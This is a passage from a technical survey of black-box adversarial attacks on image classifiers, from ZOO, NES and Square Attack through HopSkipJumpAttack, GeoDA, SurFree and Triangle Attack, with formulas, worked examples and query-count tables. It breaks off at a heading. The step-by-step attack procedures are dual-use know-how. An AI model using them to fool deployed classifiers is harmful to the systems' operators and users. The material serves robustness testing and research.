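ImageNet was much harder to attack. ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, and its perturbations were three times as large as those found with gradients (1.20 against 0.37). Each image was allowed up to 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, even though the attack worked on a coarse 32 × 32 grid and enlarged the result. One difficult targeted attack, which made the classifier label a bagel as a grand piano, first succeeded after 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries.

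### Random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used, changes all the coordinates at once. It draws m random directions u_i, with every coordinate from a standard normal distribution, and computes

ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) Σ_i [F(x + σu_i) − F(x − σu_i)] u_i,

where σ sets how far from x the queries go. Directions in which F rises quickly get a large weight, and directions in which it falls get a negative one. The attack then takes an ordinary PGD step along the sign of ĝ.

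Suppose the two random directions in the linear example are (1, 0.5) and (0.2, 1.3). The slopes along them are 5 and 5.8, and multiplying each direction by its slope gives (5, 2.5) and (1.16, 7.54). The average of these is (3.08, 5.02), compared with the true gradient of (3, 4).

With two coordinates, this saves no queries. In high dimensions, the tester can use far fewer directions (m) than coordinates (d), but the estimate is then very rough. When m is much smaller than d, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is about √(m/d). Fifty directions on Inception-v3 give a cosine of about 0.014, and barely more than half of the estimate's signs match the gradient's. NES still makes progress because the errors differ from step to step and partly cancel.

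An attack can succeed with a rough estimate of the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested this with FGSM on ImageNet at a radius of 0.05. They set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and the rest at random, so about 60% were correct in total. The attack fooled the network on more than 60% of the images.

### Using what is already known about the gradient

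*Prior Convictions* also proves that NES is close to the best possible estimator when nothing is known about the gradient in advance. To do better, an attack needs prior knowledge, and the paper identifies two kinds. Gradients at successive steps have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, so an attack can estimate one value for a whole tile of pixels.

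The resulting attack, Bandits, keeps a running estimate v of the gradient, whereas NES starts a new estimate at every step. In each round, Bandits draws a random direction u and uses two queries to compare a small move along v + δu with one along v − δu, where δ is a small number. It shifts v towards whichever raised the loss more, then moves the image along v.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry compared the two on Inception-v3 in ℓ∞, with 10,000 images and at most 10,000 queries for each:

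| Attack | Failures | Average queries when successful | Average on images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, past steps only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, past steps and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

Average query counts are often misleading when attacks succeed on different sets of images. In the second row, bandits without tiles needs 30% fewer queries than NES on the images that NES solved. Its overall average is higher only because it includes hard images on which NES failed.

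### SimBA: try a step and keep it if it helps

An attack can also test changes directly, without using gradients. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduces SimBA, which picks a direction at random from a set of perpendicular directions, such as the individual colour values. It adds a small step in that direction and keeps it if the correct class's probability falls. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step. If neither helps, it moves on to another direction. It uses each direction at most once.

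An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, because the first try often works. Because the directions are perpendicular, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is at most s√T after T steps of length s. With the step of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 400 steps give a norm of at most 4.

On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of images with an average of 1,665 queries and an ℓ2 distance of 3.98. Bandits succeeded on 80.5% with 5,251 queries and a distance of 5.00. A version of SimBA that adds smooth waves instead of changing single colour values averaged 1,283 queries but succeeded slightly less often (97.8%).

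SimBA is simple, but Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) point out in *Square Attack* that each step is small and that the attack cannot undo a step that later turns out to be bad.

### Searching the corners of the ball

In ℓ∞, an attack can take much larger steps. The ball of radius ε is a cube, and at its corners every coordinate has changed by exactly +ε or −ε. For a linear score, the best perturbation is always at a corner, which is why FGSM is optimal for such scores. Some curved scores also have their best perturbation at a corner. The earlier example, S(a, b) = 2a + b − 3ab − 1, is linear in each coordinate separately, so its highest value in the ball of radius 1 is at a corner, where it reaches 3 at (1, −1).

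Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that successful ℓ∞ perturbations of neural networks usually lie at corners of the ℓ∞ ball, except where the pixel range prevents it, although this isn't guaranteed. An attack can therefore choose only a sign for each coordinate, with no step size to set. Every query also tests a full-sized perturbation that might change the label, whereas NES uses most of its queries to measure slopes at points close to the current image.

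There are still 2^d corners, about 10^925 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the order of the search matters.

### SignHunter: flipping blocks of signs

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduces SignHunter, which starts with an arbitrary sign for every coordinate. It flips all the signs and keeps the change unless the loss falls. It then does the same with the first half of the coordinates, the second half, and each quarter, continuing down to single coordinates.

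For example, suppose a linear loss has slopes (5, 1, −2, −3) and the radius is 1. With all signs positive, the perturbation raises the loss by 5 + 1 − 2 − 3 = 1. Flipping all four signs changes this to −1, so the attack undoes the flip. Flipping only the first two gives −11, so the attack undoes that too. Flipping only the last two gives 11, the largest possible increase, after four queries.

The full search takes about 2d queries. If the loss is close to linear within the ball, the result is at least as good as FGSM with the true gradient. Flipping the coordinates one by one would take only d + 1 queries, but testing large blocks first tends to find big improvements early. This matters on ImageNet, where the attack runs out of queries long before the search is complete. With 10,000 queries on Inception-v3, the smallest blocks it finishes testing contain about 65 values.

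SignHunter fooled an ordinary MNIST network on every image at a radius of 0.3, using 12 queries on average. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, it reduced accuracy to 47.16% with at most 5,000 queries per image. PGD, which uses gradients, reduced accuracy to 45.71% with 200 iterations, so attacking without gradients took many queries and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points less.

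SignHunter is less suited to ℓ2 because it has to change every coordinate by the same amount. An ℓ2 radius of 3 on MNIST is large enough to change one pixel completely, but SignHunter has to spread the change over all 784 pixels, so each can change by only about 0.1.

### Square Attack

Square Attack searches the corners at random. Its ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, changing each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
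2. Choose a random position for a square, and a random sign for each colour channel.
3. Add 2ε or −2ε to the values in the square, according to those signs, and clip the result to the ball and the pixel range. A change of 2ε is enough to carry a value from one side of the ball to the other.
4. Query the model. Keep the change if the correct class's lead over the best rival has shrunk, and discard it otherwise.
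5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, much as gradient attacks shrink their steps. At first each square covers 5% of the image, or about 50 × 50 pixels on a 224 × 224 image. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attack halves this area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations, ending with squares of about 3 × 3 pixels.

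Squares work well because convolutional networks begin by passing small square filters over the image. A changed region affects a filter most when the filter lies entirely inside it. A 3 × 3 filter fits into a 6 × 6 square in 16 positions, but into a 3 × 12 rectangle of the same area in only 10.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested each design choice on ResNet-50. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and giving each colour channel a single sign within the square reduced it to 73. Compared with a random start, the striped start cut the median from 26 queries to 11, mostly by helping on easy images.

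They also compared Square Attack with earlier attacks on three ordinary ImageNet networks, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries for successful attacks, with the failure rate in brackets.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
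| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

On VGG-16 the median number of queries was one, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images. But these conditions are easy, because none of the networks has a defence and the radius of 0.05 is more than three times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

An ℓ2 limit applies to the perturbation as a whole, so once the limit is reached, changing one part of the image more means changing another part less. The ℓ2 version of the attack picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one, and uses the freed norm to strengthen the perturbation in the other. At a radius of 5 on Inception-v3, it failed on 7.1% of images, compared with 9.8% for Bandits and 35.5% for the smooth-wave version of SimBA.

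### A check on gradient attacks

Square Attack is also useful to testers who have gradients when those gradients are masked, meaning they are zero or misleading at a point even though an adversarial example lies nearby. Masking makes PGD fail, and it can also defeat attacks that estimate gradients from nearby points. Square Attack compares scores at points far apart, so it can get past a flat or jagged region.

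Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrated this on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which resists ℓ∞ attacks but masks its gradients in ℓ2. At an ℓ2 radius of 2.5:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 36.0% |
| SignHunter | 94.9% |
| SimBA | 75.8% |
| Bandits | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | 2.4% |

Against another MNIST defence, one run of PGD reduced accuracy to 62.4%, and PGD with 10,000 restarts reduced it to 4.1%. A single run of Square Attack, with up to 20,000 queries, reduced it to 6.1%.

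A gradient attack has strictly more information than a score-based one, so it should do at least as well. If Square Attack breaks images that the gradient attack couldn't, the gradient attack has failed and the accuracy measured with it is too high. This is why AutoAttack includes Square Attack. If Square Attack breaks no additional images, that is weaker evidence that the gradient attack worked, because Square Attack is often weaker on robust models and can also fail. For example, if a model rounds its scores coarsely, many useful changes show no improvement and the attack discards them.

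### Score-based attacks since 2025

Square Attack left little room for improvement on ordinary convolutional networks, at least at a radius of 0.05. Later attacks may improve on it more against vision transformers, because its striped start and squares both exploit convolutional filters. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) borrows ideas from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn rewards by trial and error.

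Other work improves gradient estimates. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) reduces their noise and fools an MNIST network in about a sixth of the iterations the plain method needs. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) also estimates the curvature of the loss and reuses earlier queries, which gives a three- to fourfold speed-up on a similar test. Both papers report iterations on a small network and don't compare against Square Attack, so they don't show that gradient estimation now matches random search.

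*GSBA^K* (2025) attacks the model's top K labels instead of only the first. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses six existing attacks, including NES, SimBA and Square Attack, to steer an image generator.

Gradient estimation and random search are still the two common approaches, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). MCG, the score-based attack ranked first in *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), gets part of its advantage from a substitute model.

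## With labels only: reaching the boundary and estimating its normal

Scores usually change a little whenever the input does, so almost every query in a score-based attack provides information. But labels stay the same across large regions. At (2, 1) in the linear example, the decision boundary is 1 away in ℓ2, so every query closer than that returns "positive". A tester could send a thousand such queries without learning which direction leads to the boundary.

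At a point on the boundary, a small random move is about equally likely to land on either side, and the label shows which. Label-only attacks therefore go to the boundary first, even if they reach it far from the original image, and then look for a boundary point closer to the image.

### Reaching the boundary

The attack must start from an input that the model labels differently from the original image. For an untargeted attack, random noise usually works. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, draw every pixel value at random and repeat until the label differs. In their tests of HopSkipJumpAttack, Chen and colleagues instead blended noise into the original image and increased its share until the label changed. Noise almost never produces the target label, so a targeted attack starts from a real image of the target class.

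The attack then bisects the line between this input and the original image, as in the linear example. Shrinking an interval of length 40 to less than 0.01 takes 12 queries, because 40/2¹² is about 0.0098. The attack returns the misclassified end of the final interval, so its result is always an adversarial example. If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection may not find the crossing nearest the original image.

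Bisection relies on the model giving the same input the same label every time. Chen and colleagues attacked one defence that classifies an image by a vote over random points around it, so labels near the boundary can vary between queries. They had to stop bisecting earlier, at 1% of the starting distance, to keep the attack stable.

The choice of starting image can affect the final result, especially in targeted attacks. Chen and colleagues suspect that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class can trap the attack near a poor part of the boundary. Starting from the closest available image does not always solve this. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, tried to make a network label a school bus as a sunflower, starting from three different sunflower images. After about 100,000 queries, the start furthest from the bus had led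 to the smallest perturbation. The choice seems to matter less when the attack starts from noise. When Brendel and colleagues attacked one image ten times, the runs converged to two perturbations of similar size.

### Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack was the first label-only attack to work on large image networks. It takes a random walk along the boundary:

1. Draw a random direction and move a short way along it, then adjust the point so that it is as far from the original image as before.
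2. Move slightly towards the original image.
3. Query the new point. Keep it if its label is still wrong, and otherwise go back.

The attack adjusts the lengths of both moves as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of the sideways move, about half of these moves should leave the input misclassified. The attack shortens the sideways move when the share is much lower than half and lengthens it when the share is near half or above. It adjusts the inward move in a similar way and stops when that move has shrunk almost to zero.

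Boundary Attack's final perturbations are small. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, their median length was about 15% greater than DeepFool's and a third less than the Carlini–Wagner attack's. But Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million forward passes per image, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 44 passes in total for DeepFool. A tester who needs only a barely visible perturbation can stop Boundary Attack much earlier.

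Boundary Attack needs this many queries largely because it discards failed moves. If a sideways move restores the original label, the opposite move would probably have kept the wrong one, but the attack doesn't use this information and draws another random direction. Successful moves don't help much either, because a random direction in d dimensions has an average component of only about √(2/(πd)) along the normal, ignoring its sign. For an ImageNet image that is 0.002, so a successful sideways move typically takes the image further from the boundary by only 0.2% of the move's length. The inward move then uses up this gain, and the next sideways direction is again random.

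### Evolutionary search

Boundary Attack draws its directions from the same distribution throughout, while evolution strategies adapt the distribution to what has worked so far. CMA-ES, one of the best known, draws a population of candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them, and fits the next distribution to the best ones.

In 2019, Dong and colleagues applied (1+1)-CMA-ES, a minimal version of CMA-ES, to label-only attacks. Each iteration adds random noise to the current adversarial example (the parent) to produce one offspring, then keeps whichever of the two is better. The method can query the classifier with only one image at a time, so it makes poor use of a graphics processor.

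*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) introduced DACES, which ranks a population of 23 candidates by their ℓ2 distance from the original image, with a large penalty for any that keep the original label. DACES tracks only how much each coordinate varies by itself, whereas a full CMA-ES also tracks how every pair of coordinates varies together, which would take about 23 billion numbers for an ImageNet image.

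DACES starts its search at the original image, where every candidate has the original label and the penalty doesn't distinguish between them. It therefore keeps the centre fixed and widens the distribution by a factor of about 1.5 per generation until it finds a misclassified candidate. On ResNet-50 this took at most three generations. Starting this way keeps the first adversarial example fairly close to the original image.

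Querying all 23 candidates in every generation would use up the budget quickly, so DACES queries only those whose labels matter most:

- At first, it queries only the candidate closest to the original. If that one has the wrong label, DACES assumes that the others do too.
- Once the closest candidate has returned to the original label, DACES queries the best six or so, which carry about 88% of the weight in fitting the next distribution.
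- When at least three-quarters of those have the original label, it queries the whole population. It goes back to querying six if the share falls again.

Selective querying let DACES run 80% more generations within 30,000 queries. Nearly all the saving came from the 62% of generations in which it queried only the best six candidates.

Duwe and colleagues tested the attacks on 200 images per network. The table shows median ℓ2 distances, averaged over seven ImageNet networks and four CIFAR-100 networks.

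| Attack | ImageNet: 1,000 queries | 10,000 | 30,000 | CIFAR-100: 1,000 queries | 10,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 41.98 | 3.84 | 1.76 | 13.59 | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| DACES | 20.08 | 2.38 | 1.58 | 5.41 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 21.95 | 4.35 | 2.67 | 4.06 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

DACES beat HopSkipJumpAttack on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100. One likely reason is that on ImageNet, DACES searches a coarse 16 × 16 grid and enlarges the result, while the original HopSkipJumpAttack searches every coordinate. On CIFAR-100, both search the full image. The paper's abstract says DACES has the best average on both datasets, but DACES ranks third of five on CIFAR-100 by the paper's own summary measure.

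DACES was also the fastest of the attacks timed together on ImageNet, averaging 25 seconds per image, compared with 75 for the next fastest and 301 for (1+1)-CMA-ES. These timings exclude HopSkipJumpAttack because Duwe and colleagues ran it only on a CPU, where it took 4,743 seconds and DACES took 4,332. Chen and colleagues had run HopSkipJumpAttack on a GPU, so the timings don't show that DACES is faster than a well-implemented version.

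### HopSkipJumpAttack

Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJumpAttack to learn from the failed moves that Boundary Attack discards. At a boundary point x_t, it sends B probes, each a move of length δ in a random direction u_b. It then estimates the direction of the normal as

v = (1/B) Σ_b φ_b u_b,

where φ_b is +1 if the model gives x_t + δu_b a wrong label and −1 if it gives the original label. A probe with the original label counts as evidence for the opposite direction.

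In the linear example, bisection found the boundary point (1/3, 1), which is 1.67 from the original at (2, 1). Suppose the three random directions are (0.6, −0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0). The labels are "negative", "positive" and "negative", so the weights are +1, −1 and +1. The weighted sum of the directions is (−1.2, −1.4), and the cosine of the angle between it and the true direction, (−3, −4), is 0.998.

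The full ℓ2 attack repeats four steps, where t is the number of the iteration and D is the current distance from the original image:

1. Bisect between the current misclassified point and the original to reach the boundary.
2. Estimate the normal with 100√t probes.
3. Move from the boundary point along the estimate by D/√t. If the new point has the original label, halve the move until it doesn't.
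4. Return to step 1, so that the next bisection brings the point closer to the original.

In the example, the first move is 1.67 long and ends at (−0.75, −0.27), well inside the "negative" region. Bisecting towards (2, 1) then gives the boundary point (0.97, 0.52). The distance from (2, 1) to the boundary point has fallen from 1.67 to 1.14, and the smallest possible is 1.

The ℓ∞ version moves in the direction given by the signs of the estimate's components. It then returns to the boundary by clipping the perturbed image to smaller and smaller cubes around the original.

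### Choosing the probe length

On a curved boundary, the estimate has a bias that extra probes can't remove. Chen and colleagues proved a limit on it. The cosine between the expected estimate and the gradient of S is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖₂²),

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change from point to point. Shorter probes reduce the bias, and on a flat boundary, where L is zero, there is none.

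Probes can also be too short. Bisection always leaves some gap to the boundary, and probes much shorter than that gap all get the same label. HopSkipJumpAttack sets δ to D/d and bisects until the gap is at most D/d^1.5, which takes 26 queries on ImageNet. A probe of length D/d typically moves about D/d^1.5 along the normal, just enough to cross the gap. This choice of δ also cancels d in the bias bound. Chen and colleagues tried five lengths on CIFAR-10, each ten times the one before, and 10D/d gave the best estimates.

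At a distance of 10 on ImageNet, a probe of length D/d changes a typical pixel value by less than a millionth. If the model accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 levels per colour, rounding removes nearly all of this change, so the tester needs much longer probes.

Even a small gap can leave the labels unbalanced. HopSkipJumpAttack corrects for this by subtracting the average φ value from each φ value. If 70 of 100 probes have the wrong label, the average is 0.4, so those 70 get a weight of 0.6 and the other 30 get −1.4. The correction reduces the random error when the average is further from zero than about 1/√B, or 0.1 for 100 probes.

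### How accurate the estimate is

Even without bias, the estimate is very rough in high dimensions. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected squared cosine for q mutually perpendicular probes. The calculation was done for Sign-OPT, a different label-only attack, but it applies to any estimate that adds up directions weighted by signs.

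Let n be the true unit normal and β_i the component of n along probe u_i. Each probe with the correct sign contributes |β_i| in the direction of n. The sum of q perpendicular unit vectors has length √q, so the cosine is

γ = (|β_1| + … + |β_q|) / √q.

Squaring this gives q terms of the form β_i² and q(q − 1) terms of the form |β_i||β_j|, all divided by q.

- The squares of all d components of a unit vector add up to 1, so by symmetry the average β_i² is 1/d.
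- For two different probes, write β_i = ρ cos θ and β_j = ρ sin θ. The angle θ is uniformly random and independent of ρ. The average of ρ² is 2/d, and the average of |cos θ sin θ| is 1/π, so the average of |β_i||β_j| is 2/(πd).

Adding these up gives

E[γ²] = (2(q − 1)/π + 1) / d.

HopSkipJumpAttack draws its probes independently, but random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the formula approximately holds when q is much smaller than d. The table shows the square root of the formula's value, which is the typical cosine.

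| Probes | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.065 |

With 100 probes on ImageNet, the estimate is almost 89 degrees away from the true normal, mainly because 100 probes cover very little of a space with 150,528 dimensions. Reducing each slope to a sign accounts for only a small part of the error. NES, which measures the slope along each of its q directions, has a cosine of about √(q/d), only about 25% higher than the cosine from signs alone.

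### Why such a poor estimate still helps

Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is at distance 1 from the original image, but the attack is at a boundary point 50 away. Its estimate of the normal has a cosine of 0.02 with the true normal. HopSkipJumpAttack's first move has length 50 and is almost perpendicular to the line back to the original, so the attack ends up about √(50² + 50²) = 70.7 from the original.

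The move also goes 50 × 0.02 = 1 in the direction of the normal. Along the normal, the perturbed input is now 2 from the original, while the boundary is still 1 away. The attack can therefore halve the whole perturbation before the original label returns. This leaves a distance of 35.4, which is 29% less than before the move, even though the direction was 89 degrees off the normal.

More generally, if the nearest boundary point is at distance r, the best move reduces D to about

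D / √(1 + γ²D²/r²).

The benefit shrinks as the attack gets closer. At D = 10, with r still 1, the same estimate reduces the distance by only 2%, while an estimate from 1,000 probes reduces it by 16%. Ten rounds of 100 probes would reduce it by about as much on a flat boundary, but each round needs its own bisection, which is one reason to make the batches larger as the attack proceeds.

Chen and colleagues also proved that the angle between the perturbation and the normal shrinks to zero, which must be true of the smallest perturbation. But the proof assumes two classes and exact gradients, so it doesn't cover estimates from labels. It also requires moves that shrink slightly faster than the D/√t that the attack uses. Even when the proof applies, the attack may end at a boundary point that is closer to the original input than its neighbours are but not the closest overall.

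### Reported query savings

Chen and colleagues gave HopSkipJumpAttack and Boundary Attack the same starting points and compared their median ℓ2 distances:

| Test | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
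| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

In all three tests, HopSkipJumpAttack did better with 5,000 queries than Boundary Attack did with 20,000. The gap was wider in ℓ∞. With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack fooled the CIFAR-10 ResNet within 8/255 on about 70% of images, while Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do the same.

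Targeted attacks on ImageNet still required many queries. The targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients, reached an average distance of 0.96, and HopSkipJumpAttack remained far from that after 25,000 queries. Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJumpAttack matched that distance with 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but only for untargeted attacks, which are easier.

HopSkipJumpAttack can also attack models that have no gradients. Chen and colleagues tested it on a handwritten-digit classifier that turned every pixel black or white, then passed the image to a random forest, which classifies by a vote among many decision trees. The attack reached a median ℓ2 distance of 3 in 3,000 queries, while Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000 queries.

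### qFool: searching from the original image

Liu and colleagues' attack, qFool, estimates the normal in much the same way. HopSkipJumpAttack moves away from its boundary point along the estimated normal, whereas qFool starts again from the original image and searches for the boundary in that direction. The idea is that if the boundary is nearly flat, the normal at one boundary point is almost the same as at the point nearest the original image.

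In the linear example, moving from (2, 1) along the estimate (−1.2, −1.4) reaches the boundary at a distance of 1.002, compared with 1.14 after one round of HopSkipJumpAttack. But qFool depends more on an accurate estimate. If the boundary is flat and at distance r, a direction whose cosine with the normal is γ reaches it at distance r/γ. By the cosine formula, this distance is about 50 times the minimum with 100 probes on ImageNet and 5 times with 10,000.

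Real boundaries curve, so qFool repeats the process from each new boundary point. It adds probes in small groups and starts the next iteration when another group no longer improves the perturbation enough. It also adjusts the probe length so that about half the probes fall on each side of the boundary. With 10,000 queries, most images took two to four iterations, and the last iteration used most of the queries. The probes within an iteration don't depend on one another, so a tester can send them together.

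At about 10,000 queries on three ImageNet networks, qFool's perturbations were 2.7 to 6.3 times shorter than Boundary Attack's. They were still 6 to 25 times longer than those DeepFool found with gradients.

In targeted attacks, the starting image is too far from the original to treat the boundary as flat, so qFool moves slightly off the boundary along the estimated normal and searches between that point and the original, much as HopSkipJumpAttack does. qFool improves faster than Boundary Attack at first, but Boundary Attack catches up at around 100,000 queries.

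### GeoDA: dividing queries between iterations

GeoDA, which Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, introduced, extends qFool's approach to other norms and replaces the greedy rule with a calculated one. It treats the boundary near the image as the flat surface

w · (x − x_B) = 0,

where x_B is a boundary point and w is the estimated normal. GeoDA searches from the original image along the shortest route to this surface (w in ℓ2, the signs of w in ℓ∞) until the label changes, estimates the normal again at the new boundary point, and repeats.

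A third version changes as few coordinates as possible. It pushes the coordinates with the steepest estimated slopes to the ends of their ranges, and uses the flat surface instead of model queries to decide how many to change. With 500 queries, it fooled ResNet-50 on 88% of images while changing a median of 4.3% of the coordinates. The gradient attack SparseFool fooled the network on every image and changed only 0.23%.

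For ℓ2, Rahmati and colleagues proved that with exact normals and a boundary that doesn't curve too sharply, the excess over the smallest distance eventually shrinks by a constant factor λ at each iteration. With N_i probes, iteration i adds a random error proportional to 1/√N_i, and the later iterations shrink that error too. After T iterations, its effect is roughly proportional to

λ^(T−i) / √N_i.

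Errors in the last iteration therefore matter most. The best division of a fixed budget is the one where an extra probe would reduce the total error by the same amount in any iteration. This requires λ^(−i) N_i^(−3/2) to be constant, so each iteration should get λ^(−2/3) times as many probes as the one before.

Rahmati and colleagues chose λ = 0.6 after trying several values on ten images, which makes the factor about 1.4. If the first iteration uses 70 probes, the next nine use 98, 138, 194, 273, 384, 540, 759, 1,067 and 1,500. The ten iterations use about 5,000 queries in total, almost a third of them in the last. In their tests, this division did better than equal batches, and a single large batch did worst because the attack then never estimates the normal at a closer point.

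They then compared GeoDA with other attacks on 350 ImageNet images, again using ResNet-50. The table gives median ℓ2 distances when each attack searches all coordinates.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | Iterations in 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 | 800 |
| qFool | 16.05 | 7.52 | 1.12 | 3 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 | 42 |
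| GeoDA | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 | 14 |

GeoDA had the lowest median distance at each query budget. At 20,000 queries it needed a third as many iterations as HopSkipJumpAttack, so it can send queries in larger batches. Its lead in distance is less certain. On the same type of network, Chen and colleagues measured medians of 9.75, 2.30 and 0.84 for HopSkipJumpAttack, all lower than GeoDA's. They used a different set of 100 images, which may have been easier to attack, but the two sets of HopSkipJumpAttack results differ by more than GeoDA's lead at 1,000 and 5,000 queries.

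## With labels only: geometric ways to move closer

HopSkipJumpAttack, qFool and GeoDA use most of their queries to estimate the normal, then move or search along the estimate. Later attacks try to use each direction more effectively, whether it is an estimated normal or random. The original image x, the current boundary point x_b and one further direction define a plane, in which the attack can use elementary geometry to choose the next point to query.

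### The circle between the two points

A flat boundary crosses this plane in a straight line through x_b. The point on that line nearest to x is where a perpendicular from x meets it, so the lines from this point to x and x_b form a right angle. By the converse of Thales' theorem, the point lies on the circle whose diameter runs from x to x_b. An attack can therefore find the nearest boundary point in the plane by searching along this circle.

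In the linear example, x is (2, 1) and bisection gave the boundary point (1/3, 1). The circle has centre (7/6, 1) and radius 5/6. It meets the boundary again at (1.4, 0.2), which is the boundary point nearest to x because the input has only two coordinates, so the circle's plane is the whole input space.

If x_b is at distance D from x, a point on the circle at an angle θ from the current direction is at distance D cos θ. For example, turning by 30 degrees while staying misclassified cuts a distance of 5 to 4.33. If the boundary is flat, all turns up to a certain angle keep the wrong label and all larger ones restore the original, so the attack can find that angle by bisection. Whatever the boundary's shape, any other misclassified point on the circle is closer to x than x_b is.

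### SurFree

While an attack estimates the normal, its perturbation doesn't shrink. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, skip the estimate and use random planes. Each iteration draws a random direction perpendicular to the current one and to up to 100 recent ones, then searches the circle:

1. Try turns of 30, −30, 20, −20, 10 and −10 degrees, stopping at the first that gives a wrong label.
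2. If all six fail, drop the direction and make the turns 2% smaller for the next one.
3. If one succeeds, bisect between it and the next larger turn, using at most ten queries.

Each iteration uses at most 16 queries. If the boundary is flat, searching every perpendicular direction once would lead to the nearest boundary point, but each direction brings the attack only slightly closer. For example, if the boundary is at distance 1 from an ImageNet image and the attack is at distance 50, the nearest boundary point in a typical random plane is still 49.6 away.

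For curved boundaries, SurFree has an option that finds a third boundary point at half the angle, fits a quadratic curve to the three distances and moves to the curve's minimum. This takes two more bisections, and on MNIST the extra queries slowed the attack. Where the misclassified region is narrow, even a small turn can move the point outside it, and each failed direction wastes six queries.

SurFree works best with small query budgets. Within 500 queries, it found adversarial examples within an ℓ2 distance of 10 from the original for 44% of ImageNet images, compared with 25% for GeoDA and 13% for HopSkipJumpAttack.

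### Triangle Attack

The original image, the current misclassified input and the next one form a triangle, and *Triangle Attack* (2021) uses its angles to choose the next input. Let β be the angle at x and α the angle at the new input. By the law of sines, the new distance is

D · sin(α + β) / sin α.

With α = 90° this is D cos β, the same as for the circle. With D = 5 and β = 30°, an α of 80° gives 4.77 and an α of 100° gives 3.89. A larger α puts the new input closer to x, but also makes it more likely to have the original label. The attack adjusts α as it runs and searches over β.

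A random line through x sets the plane, and the attack tries triangles in it until the new corner is misclassified. Testing each corner takes one query, and the attack doesn't bisect back to the boundary afterwards. The law of sines holds whatever the shape of the boundary, so a misclassified corner with a shorter side is always closer to x. But if the misclassified region is narrow, the plane may not contain such a corner.

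*Triangle Attack* was designed for budgets of about 1,000 queries, and *Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack* (2024) reports that its success rate at that budget is much higher than that of earlier label-only attacks. It improves little with more queries. In tests on an ImageNet ResNet-50 in *CGBA*, Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) found that Triangle Attack's median ℓ2 distance fell from 6.26 after 1,000 queries to 4.73 after 20,000, while SurFree's fell from 8.44 to 0.97.

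### Tangent Attack

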